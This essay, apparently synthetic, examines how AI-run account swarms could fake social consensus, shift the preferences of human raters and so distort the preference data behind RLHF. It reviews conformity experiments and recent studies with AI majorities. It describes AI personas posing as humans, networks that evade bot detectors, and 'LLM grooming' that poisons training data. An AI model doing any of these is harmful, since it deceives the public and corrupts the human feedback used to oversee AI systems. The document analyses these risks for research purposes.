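# Learning from human preferences shaped by AI-manufactured social proof

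## Preference learning and manufactured agreement

Preference learning methods train AI systems on human judgments of their outputs. Developers use them when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF treats the preferences people state as a guide to what an AI system should do. But people's preferences depend in part on what they believe others prefer, and AI systems can now fake the evidence for that belief. A network of automated accounts can make a rare opinion look common. Some people who see it may change their minds, and some of those people will later rate an AI system's answers. Their ratings then help train the next model. How strong each of these effects is and what developers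 should do with the ratings are separate questions, and answering the first may not settle the second.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then collect human judgments of outputs, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

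Raters are the people who supply the judgments. Some are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two replies in a chat window. Developers usually ask raters to compare texts rather than score them because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a person cannot attach a meaningful number to a paragraph but can reliably say that one paragraph is better than another.

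Training needs numbers all the same, and the usual way to get them from comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two replies, and r(x, y) for the score of a reply to that prompt. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ > y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

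The log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ equal the difference between their scores. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Adding five points to both scores does not change these probabilities.

Nobody observes the scores directly, so the developer trains a neural network to score every reply, adjusting it until the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the result as a "learned judge" whose predicted win rates match the human ones in the data. The network learns how often people choose one reply over another, but the comparisons carry no information about why.

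In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies that score well. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, since a model trained only to raise its score can drift into odd text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a model's learning environment as "partly social", because its reward comes from human judgment or from a learned stand-in for it.

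RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check. The newer method helps little with a question such as whether a town should build a bypass, because no program can mark the answer right or wrong. For such questions, human preference is still the obvious thing to consult.

### What the method takes for granted

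The score r in the formula depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the rater has recently read or thinks other people believe. *EGPO* states the model in terms of an "implicit reward oracle", a hidden source of scores that underlies people's choices and that the comparisons reveal with some noise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe three assumptions a developer makes by using RLHF: each person has a preference about the reply, the rating task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Researchers have long debated the pooling. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about the first two assumptions, which together mean that preferences exist before anyone asks about them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) identifies much the same premise as central to RLHF, namely that people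 can report their preferences as stable judgments made on the spot.

Preference learning also assumes, though writers on the method state this less often, that preferences are independent of the AI systems they help to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides a small piece of evidence against this assumption. In a human study, priming people to hold different beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed the preferences they gave by a statistically significant amount. This shows that a rater's beliefs about the system can affect data that is then treated as evidence of which behaviour is better, though the study did not directly test the effect of other people's opinions.

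Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons satisfy the assumptions well enough, particularly where one reply is clearly better. They set three conditions: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable over time, and the rating interface does not distort those views. These conditions tend to fail on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where people often construct a preference when asked, based on whatever considerations are salient. Their answers then only partly reflect what they value. Seeing that many others agree can presumably be one of those considerations.

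### Social proof and its counterfeit

Social proof is other people's apparent choices or opinions, taken as a reason to choose or think the same. Conformity experiments show that it influences people, and relying on it is often sensible. A newcomer to a town who hears that most long-term residents dislike a road scheme has learned something about the scheme, because the residents have used the road for years. The inference works because the residents formed their opinions more or less separately. A hundred people who have each looked at a plan provide better evidence than one person who has, but a hundred accounts run by one person provide no more evidence than that person does, and quite possibly less, since the operator may not believe what the accounts say.

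Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree, produced by AI-run accounts or personas. The fullest account of it comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article that appeared as a Policy Forum in the journal *Science*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

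1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can deploy across platforms.

Older botnets inflate the frequency of a message with scripts, fixed schedules and copied text. The copying also helps platforms catch them, because separate people rarely post the same words at the same minute. Swarm agents could each write something different, in the slang of the group they have joined, and reply when somebody argues. Some networks fall between the two. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites Yang and Menczer's discovery of a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to post propaganda automatically, coordinated their follows and retweets, and evaded leading bot detectors.

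Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation as a baseline for what human labour could do. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes this partly to limits on cost and speed that AI could remove. That is plausible, but cheaper production does not by itself make a message reach or persuade anyone.

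A swarm of AI agents can create synthetic consensus by posting the same position in communities that have little contact with each other and liking one another's posts. A reader who sees the position in several unrelated places concludes that all sorts of people hold it, moves towards it, and may then pass it on to friends who never saw an automated account. None of the posts has to be false. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the article, likewise places the central risk in the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing, and not only in false content.

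Schroeder, Cha and colleagues treat the shift from human-run to AI-driven influence operations as already under way, and they point to deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also say that pro-Kremlin networks appear to be using "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text meant for the crawlers that gather training data. Grooming reaches a model through the text it is trained on rather than through raters' preferences, so it is a neighbouring problem. However, they explicitly label the pathways of harm as "conditional claims that may materialize". That label covers synthetic consensus and the claim that citizens update on their peers' opinions more than on evidence, even though the sentence making that claim contains no "may". Swarms that run millions of small experiments on their audience, or that tip a community's norms, are also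 projections. They also name trends that could weaken the effect, including growing scepticism towards unverified content and a move to smaller communities.

### How far swarms have been deployed

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* article, is the most careful recent assessment. It finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It also describes four levels of increasing autonomy, which are useful for interpreting news reports. At the first level, human operators use AI to write, translate or vary messages. The second level involves coordinated synthetic personas that have distinct identities but still need substantial human direction. The third consists of adaptive campaigns, in which agents work with less supervision and change their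 messages or targets in response to engagement. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals.

The two lower levels are now routine. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, records some form of generative AI in every network of coordinated fake accounts that Meta disrupted and described there. One commercial operation based in Israel created counterfeit social proof by using clusters of automated accounts to write relevant comments under posts, so that its main pages would look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram and 215 Facebook accounts in that case. But according to the same report, Meta had not yet seen threat actors deploy agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, "extensively at scale".

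In September, ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which carries most of a New York Times investigation, reported a stronger claim. Unnamed US officials said that AI agents had handled every stage of several campaigns, from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts, and traced the campaigns to China, Iran and two Israeli companies. If they are right, some operators have reached the third level or come close to it. But the campaigns may have been limited in skill and reach. The people who described them also called them crude. One of the companies, IntelEye, told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that their comments were not very successful at raising engagement, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Meta also gave a more modest description of what appears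 to be the same Iranian campaign, with 35 accounts, AI-generated material in some of the posts, and about 79,400 followers on Instagram. A Meta spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

Tools for synthetic consensus are already in use, mostly under human direction. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether the campaigns move public opinion. None of these accounts reports a campaign aimed at the people who rate AI systems. But raters read the same feeds as everyone else, so an operator who wanted only to sway a local election could unintentionally change the preferences that reward models learn from.

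### Fabricated labels and influenced preferences

A row of preference data holds a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply was preferred. Rows that look identical can be produced in quite different ways.

A preference label may come from a bot posing as a person. Such a label is fabricated and reflects no human preference. This is a security problem, and a developer who finds such a label has no reason to keep it.

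In other cases, a real person chose sincerely but would have chosen differently without exposure to synthetic consensus. This is an influenced preference, the subject of everything that follows. Deleting it is more serious than deleting a bot's entry because it disregards what somebody actually wants, but keeping it lets whoever ran the fake accounts influence what the model learns.

People also change their minds because they hear a sound argument or learn that others really do agree. A resident might come to support a bypass after reading the traffic figures or an honest survey of the neighbours. Other people influence nearly all preferences, so a developer who discarded every preference influenced this way would have very little left.

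It is not always clear whether manufactured agreement shaped a preference. Suppose a fake persona posts a good argument and a reader finds it convincing. Whether the synthetic consensus had any effect depends on whether the reader would have been persuaded by the same argument from a single named author. Or suppose a rater never sees an automated account but has real friends who were deceived by one. The friends sincerely agree, but their agreement is based on a fake account. In both cases, the answer depends on what would have happened without the false agreement, which a row of data does not show. At best, a researcher can compare groups of people who did and did not see the false agreement.

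In an invented example, a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars at weekends, and a user asks an AI model what the town should do. The model produces two replies of equal length and quality. Reply A recommends closing the street, and reply B recommends keeping it open. The developer asks a large number of local raters which reply is better. Without exposure to synthetic consensus, 40% of them would prefer A. But half of the raters have recently seen a social media feed in which AI personas posing as residents praise the idea of closing the street. Chance determined who saw the feed, so the two halves are otherwise alike. Every rater is a real person answering honestly, and the feed contained no new facts about the street.

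## How seeing others agree changes what people say and want

In the street example, half of the raters have seen a feed in which invented residents praise the closure. Psychologists have run similar experiments since the early twentieth century, using coached students, rigged panels of lights or made-up statistics instead of AI personas. In the earliest ones, they asked students for their opinions, told them what experts or large groups of their peers thought, and later asked again. Edward Thorndike reported changing adults' aesthetic preferences this way. Asch recalled in a 1955 *Scientific American* article that the consensus was often fictitious and that many people moved towards it. He was suspicious of how easily this worked. The students may have changed their minds, or they may only have given the answer they thought a good subject should give.

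Psychologists call these possibilities conversion, which changes what a person privately thinks or wants, and compliance, which changes only what the person says in front of others. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational influence, where people follow others because their agreement seems to be evidence, from normative influence, where people follow others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence tends to go with conversion and normative influence with compliance, though most real situations contain some of each.

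### Lights, lines and unanimous majorities

In a completely dark room, a small stationary light appears to move, and people have nothing nearby to measure the movement against. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, asked 19 people to estimate the distance 100 times each, alone. Each person settled on a typical distance, and these ranged from about a third of an inch to nearly ten inches. He then tested eight pairs and eight groups of three, whose members called out their estimates. In half of the groups, each member first had a session alone, and their estimates converged once they met. In one pair, the two median estimates differed by 6.81 inches when the members worked alone and by 0.34 inches in their third session together.

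In the other groups, people made their first estimates together and agreed almost at once. When they came back on a different day and worked alone, they mostly kept close to the group's figure. Only the experimenter was listening by then, so a wish to fit in does not explain much of this. They seem to have come to believe the group's answer, although on a question where they had very little else to go on. People who first made estimates alone converged less closely than people who started in a group, which suggests that already having their own answer gave them some protection against the group's influence.

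Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested how a group affects people's answers when the right answer is plain. He seated a male student with a majority of, usually, seven to nine others and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were confederates, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The student spoke next to last. People who judged the lines without a group made errors less than 1% of the time, while the 123 students who faced the majority made errors on 36.8% of the misleading rounds. About a quarter of these students never gave in, and roughly another quarter gave in on at least eight of the 12 misleading rounds.

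Interviews afterwards found both motives. Some students had decided that the group must be right. Others saw the lines correctly throughout but could not bear to disagree openly. In a variation with 14 students, the majority still spoke aloud but the student wrote his answers down, and errors fell to 12.5%. These answers were still not fully private, because 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

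Asch also varied the size and unanimity of the majority. A single opponent had little effect. Two opponents produced errors 13.6% of the time and three produced errors 31.8% of the time, but going up to fifteen added little more. Unanimity mattered more than size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the student's errors dropped to 9%. This may make synthetic consensus less effective on open platforms, where somebody usually disagrees. An operator would have to drown out the real dissenters or pick a community where few real people post. But lines are easy to judge, and a lone dissenter may do less to help people resist the majority on questions where they have no clear view of their own.

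Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two motives by removing the audience. They gave Asch's task to 101 students, each of whom faced 24 misleading rounds. Some students sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed what three other participants had chosen. An accomplice controlled the lights, so the majority was simulated. The researchers offered some of these students theatre tickets if their group was among the most accurate. They asked others to write down their own answer, on paper or on an erasable pad, before seeing anyone else's.

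| Situation | Average errors in the majority's direction |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a group prize | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, own answer first on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, own answer first on paper | 1.37 |

Making answers anonymous removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that students also treated the others' answers as evidence about the lines. That inference is reasonable, but some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so part of the remaining 5.92 errors may reflect normative influence. The prize for accuracy more than doubled the errors, and seven of the fifteen students who could win it mentioned an obligation to their group without being asked. Each condition had only 11 to 15 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

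Writing an answer down first helped a great deal, particularly on paper, perhaps because students thought someone might read the sheet. A developer could likewise ask raters to record their own answers before the rating page displays other people's votes. This would not help with the street feed, which the raters saw before they opened the rating page.

Later experiments confirm Asch's basic result, though people conformed somewhat less. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments using his line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average effect was 0.92 standard deviations. People made errors on an average of 29% of the misleading rounds, and on 25% in the experiments closest to Asch's. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where surveys found more emphasis on the group than on the individual.

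Conformity was not significantly lower in the 14 experiments where the majority would never learn a participant's answer. It should have been lower if, as Bond and Smith thought, people in conformity experiments were mostly complying, which means agreeing in public without being persuaded. The experimenter could still see the answers, and 14 experiments is not many, but the result fits badly with their view.

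Their analysis is also limited to experiments in which the other group members were present, either in the same room or in neighbouring booths. It excluded experiments in which participants only received information about what absent people had said. A feed full of AI personas is much more like the excluded experiments.

### From lines to opinions

A rater who compares two replies about a street closure is giving an opinion, not measuring something. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested whether people conform on political opinions as they do when judging the lengths of lines. They recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and seated each with five confederates. When the confederates gave a wrong answer about the lines, participants made errors 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The groups then answered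 five yes-or-no political questions aloud, and the confederates' answers were chosen at random. After hearing the group say that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% of those who heard the group say the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and note that it is close to the result for lines. That comparison makes the political result look stronger than it is, because the 38 points separate people whom the confederates pushed in opposite directions, and nobody answered the questions without a group. If both pushes were equally strong, a single majority moved opinion by about 19 points. The questions were also moderate, participants may rarely have thought about them, and everybody answered in public. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people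 will say in front of strangers, but much weaker evidence of what they think.

Franzen and Mader also describe an older experiment by Crutchfield in which the answers were anonymous, so participants had no audience to please. He asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of 50 people who believed that others had agreed. Both samples were small.

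Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied 58 participants' opinions on a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only received written information against their view. But people in a discussion hear arguments as well as learning how many others agree, so we can't attribute the difference to agreement alone.

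Paying people for correct answers is another way to separate the motives. It should reduce conformity among people who only want to avoid embarrassment, while those who treat the majority as evidence have no such reason to conform less and may follow it more closely. The experiments that Franzen and Mader review have conflicting results, and the difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness identification tasks alongside two confederates who were always wrong. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity roughly in half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to trivia questions and asked them to answer. Higher payments for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often.

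People who are unsure may follow the crowd because they are trying to get the answer right. This is worrying for preference data, because a conscientious rater facing an unfamiliar question about town planning is in much the same position as someone guessing at trivia for money.

### Songs and votes

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied social influence on musical taste, where nobody can be wrong about what they enjoy. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

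In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The popular songs also varied from world to world. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in these worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. The effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. People in these worlds never met each other, so they had little chance to win each other's approval.

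The counts in that experiment were real, but in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) falsified the counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants. They inverted the ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people in the distorted markets downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that many tried what the crowd seemed to like and were disappointed.

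In one respect, music markets make the danger to preference data look greater than it is. A download count can make a song successful just by getting more people to play it, without changing how much anybody likes it. This effect doesn't arise when a rater compares two replies, because the rater sees both regardless of their popularity.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied a situation closer to the rater's, in which people judged short texts. Working with a social news site, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a single fake vote as soon as they appeared. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. Fake upvotes raised the scores of comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not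 those on economics or information technology. A developer might well collect votes like these as preference data.

### Why fake agreement can persuade a reasonable person

It would be a mistake to treat all of this as weakness or laziness. Suppose a resident has no idea whether closing the main street would be good for the town and starts at even odds. Other residents are right about such things 60% of the time, and they make up their minds independently. Bayes' rule states how far the resident should move on hearing from them:

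new odds = old odds × P(what they say, if the closure is good) / P(what they say, if it is bad)

Each neighbour is 60% likely to favour the closure if it is good and 40% likely if it is bad, so one voice in favour multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Ten independent voices in favour multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. A resident who started out undecided should now be about 98% sure that the closure is good, even though each neighbour is right only 60% of the time.

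If one operator runs all ten accounts, the other nine add no evidence to the first. If the operator honestly reports a judgment as good as any other resident's, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the resident should be 60% sure. If the operator would praise the closure whether or not it was good for the town, both probabilities in the fraction are equal, and the odds should not change. The resident who ends up 98% sure has reasoned correctly, but from the false premise that the accounts belong to ten different people.

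Even slight suspicion can make unanimous agreement much less persuasive. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 1% chance that all ten voices belong to an operator who would say the same thing either way. Ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time would all endorse a good closure only about 0.6% of the time, so unanimity is itself a sign that an operator may be behind the voices. By the same formula, the odds that the closure is good are about 1.6 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. The drawback is that ten honest neighbours would now persuade the resident hardly more than one would.

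The calculation treats the closure as something people can be right or wrong about, but it also applies to tastes, to the extent that other people's enjoyment of a song predicts one's own. People don't follow the calculation exactly. It implies that fifteen people who agree should be far more convincing than three, but Asch found little difference in their effect.

### Whether people notice that the voices are one voice

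Some of Asch's students suspected that the rest of the group were "sheep" copying the first person to answer. If they were right, the majority's agreement was little better evidence than one person's opinion, but many of these students went along with it anyway.

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) tested the most obvious kind of non-independent opinions, those repeated by one person. Across six studies, participants read opinions from members of a group and estimated how widely the group shared them. An opinion seemed more common when three members each expressed it than when one member expressed it once. But when one member repeated it three times, the effect was about 90% as large as with three different people. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to repetition making an opinion feel familiar, which people take as a sign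 that it is popular. A swarm of AI-run accounts can create this impression more easily because it repeats an opinion under different names.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read several news reports that reached the same conclusion. In one version the reports drew on different primary sources, and in another they all relied on a single source. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way. This was true even immediately after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable, so they seem to have known the principle but failed to apply it.

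Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) replied in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* that participants may have been unsure whether the different sources were independent. When the researchers made this independence clear, people gave more weight to genuine consensus than to a repeated source. This is a good objection to the claim that people cannot tell the two apart. It is less reassuring about swarms, because people need to see how sources are related before they can discount them, and a swarm hides those relationships.

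### How much of the change is real, and how long it lasts

*Influencing and Conforming* gives the usual textbook view that informational influence produces private acceptance and long-lasting changes in belief. The evidence for private acceptance is fairly good. Sherif's participants kept the group's figure when they were alone, Deutsch and Gerard's students went on making errors behind partitions, and visitors to the music site followed download counts that carried no social reward. But the share of conformity that is conversion varies with the situation. Much of it is probably compliance when the question is easy and others are watching, while conversion better explains most of the conformity that remains when the question is unfamiliar and the answer is private.

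It is more doubtful that the effect is "long-lasting". In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*, Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, showed them how a peer group had supposedly rated each face, and had them rate the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. The ratings still leaned towards the group's after one and three days, but not after seven. People were unlikely to be conforming just for appearances days after seeing the group's ratings, so Huang and colleagues concluded that their private views had changed, but only for a short time.

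The three-day duration may not apply to other judgments or to repeated exposure. People have no reason to defend or build on a rating of a stranger's face, but a political opinion can last longer because they repeat it, find reasons for it and discuss it with friends. Mallinson and Hatemi cite an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which changes in political attitudes persisted after participants faced a unanimously opposed group, even without discussion. Huang and colleagues also showed each group rating only once, whereas an operator can keep a feed running for months.

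Compliance is easier to correct for in preference data than conversion. If the street feed only made raters reluctant to oppose the closure in public, their labels would not match what they wanted, and a developer could recover their real preferences by making the rating page private and convincing them that it was private. If the feed converted them, privacy would not change their labels. They would choose reply A because they now preferred it, and their labels would accurately reflect a preference that the feed had influenced.

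Even a temporary change in a rater's preference can have a lasting effect on the training data, because the recorded label stays the same after the rater changes back. Suppose a rater sees the feed on Monday, chooses reply A on Tuesday, and prefers B again by the following Monday. The developer will still train on a vote for A. Asking the same raters again a week or two later would catch some of these cases, provided the feed had stopped in the meantime.

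## Experiments and field evidence on agreement produced by AI

In the experiments described so far, participants responded to other people, or to lights and numbers that they believed represented other people. Three AI agents may all run on the same model, and someone who knows this has little reason to count them as three separate opinions. It therefore matters a great deal whether participants know that the agents are AI. In most experiments on AI majorities, the researchers tell them, whereas synthetic consensus depends on AI that passes for human.

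### Majorities that people know are AI

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All the groups heard the same arguments in the same order, so the larger groups had more agents speaking but no additional arguments. The analysis covers 93 people, about 30 in each group, though the paper also gives the total as 94.

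When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but the comparison included only 63 people. Song and colleagues also analysed the two topics separately and found a significant gap on one but not the other. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did, perhaps because facing five opponents felt coercive and made some participants hold more firmly to their views.

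Participants felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, but they did not report relying more on the agents for information. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. This looks like normative influence, which tends to produce compliance. However, participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversation, when they no longer had a reason to please the agents, though they may still have wanted to please the researchers. Song and colleagues did not check whether the change in opinion lasted.

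*The More, The Stronger?* (2025), a workshop paper, tested the effect of several agents on a question of taste. People discussed two paintings with either one agent or five, and those with five shifted significantly further towards the agents' opinion. They may have had less reason to resist because few people feel that their judgment of a painting is under attack. According to the paper, the size of the effect may depend on prior beliefs and on whether the comments seem inauthentic, among other things.

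Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, compared different patterns of disagreement. Their 127 participants each talked with three agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed with them. In the third, one agent opposed the participant from the start, a second joined it in round three, and the last joined in round four. Each participant discussed a factual statement, such as whether koalas are bears, and a question of value, such as whether customers must always tip. They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after every round.

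On the factual statements, a majority of opponents changed opinions more than spreading dissent did, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the round. On the questions of value, the pattern of disagreement made almost no difference (0.00 to 0.15 standard deviations), even though Lee and Lee had picked topics on which people were unlikely to hold extreme views. A street closure is more like the questions of value, such as tipping, than the factual statements, such as those about koalas.

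These figures measure how far people moved in either direction. Once Lee and Lee accounted for direction, the three patterns no longer differed reliably, even on the factual statements. Their fitted model implies that, on average across the three, people moved about nine points away from their starting side on the facts and about one point further towards it on the questions of value.

This result doesn't prove that AI majorities have no effect on people's values. Each group had only about 42 people, and Lee and Lee's confidence intervals extend about half a standard deviation in either direction. The experiment also had no condition without agents. It compared three opponents with one opponent and two allies, so it cannot show the agents' overall effect. Still, the result fits poorly with Song and colleagues' finding, and neither sample is large enough to settle the question.

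### Unanimous panels and dissenters

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people a task with right answers. Participants read 50 short profiles and predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. They then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right 70% of the time, and answered again. Larger panels did not reliably make people switch more often. Agreement within the panel made much more difference. This is how often participants with a panel of five gave up their own answer for the majority's:

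| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating, much as one person who answered truthfully did in Asch's experiments, but the drop on income was not significant. Social pressure need not explain all of this pattern, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign panels to agree or disagree, and models presumably agree more often on easy cases. Unanimous panels of five were highly accurate, so following them was often sensible.

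But people also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. On the income task with three models, participants whose first answer was right kept it 60% of the time when only a majority of the panel was wrong, and 21% of the time when the whole panel was wrong. Some wrote afterwards that a view had seemed more correct because the models kept repeating it. Song and colleagues' participants had not treated agreement as information in this way. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to the task, since their own questions had right answers and Song and colleagues' did not. If they are right, labelled AI agreement would affect a rater checking which reply is accurate more than one deciding which policy to favour.

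Another 88 people saw panels of three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. They switched about as often as people who saw plain panels. The study still presented the advisers as AI, so it tested only a friendlier appearance.

Disagreement may also matter more than agreement when the AI is a companion instead of an adviser. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI agent urge 480 people to eat better. Three quarters of them had an AI companion that the agent was also trying to persuade. Among people who had chatted with the companion beforehand, attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale if it was persuaded than if it resisted. Compared with having no companion, however, a persuaded companion made no significant difference, while a resistant one reduced the improvement by 0.36 points. An operator building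 a synthetic consensus might gain more from driving away a few real dissenters than from adding more supporters.

### Voices that pass for human

People who think an AI voice is human cannot discount it for being AI, so a covert AI majority looks to them like a majority of people. Asch's confederates, Deutsch and Gerard's lights and the falsified download counts all simulated human agreement. Those older experiments may therefore be a better guide to synthetic consensus than experiments with labelled agents, but only if the AI is convincing.

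Single pieces of AI-written text can be convincing. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, people who did not know which contributions to the BBC programme *Question Time* were real rated the AI-written ones higher on all three qualities. Keeping up a convincing account for months is harder. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) considered having GPT-4 leave public comments on Reddit. They found it extremely difficult to get varied, specific and believable comments, and the results were mostly generic and repetitive. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models write better.

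Voices that sound human may still fail to persuade if they also sound coordinated. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) analysed what their 127 participants wrote about the agents. When the agents seemed repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that they were working together and became more attached to their own view. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the lone dissenter, which seemed independent. These people were looking for signs that several voices were really one, and a swarm would hide many of those signs.

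Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each one a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Each participant saw the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The rewritten statement went to new participants, and this continued for eight rounds. One network had 200 people. In another, 100 people shared the work equally with the AI model Grok, and nobody learned which statements came from it.

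Gaubert and colleagues coded each statement as 1 (for the claim), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against it) and used the variance to measure polarization. The variance started close to 1 in every network. After eight rounds it was 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one, where no statements against the claim remained. This could mean that a hidden AI presence draws a group towards one view, but the difference could also be chance, since they ran each of these networks only once. They ran an AI-only version many times, and their reported results imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, which is larger than the 0.25 gap between the human and mixed networks.

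The experiment also asked people what the group would accept, which may have differed from what they privately believed, and the AI participants were not campaigning for a side. It is therefore evidence about how statements change as they pass through a mixed group, but it does not show whether a covert majority changes what people want.

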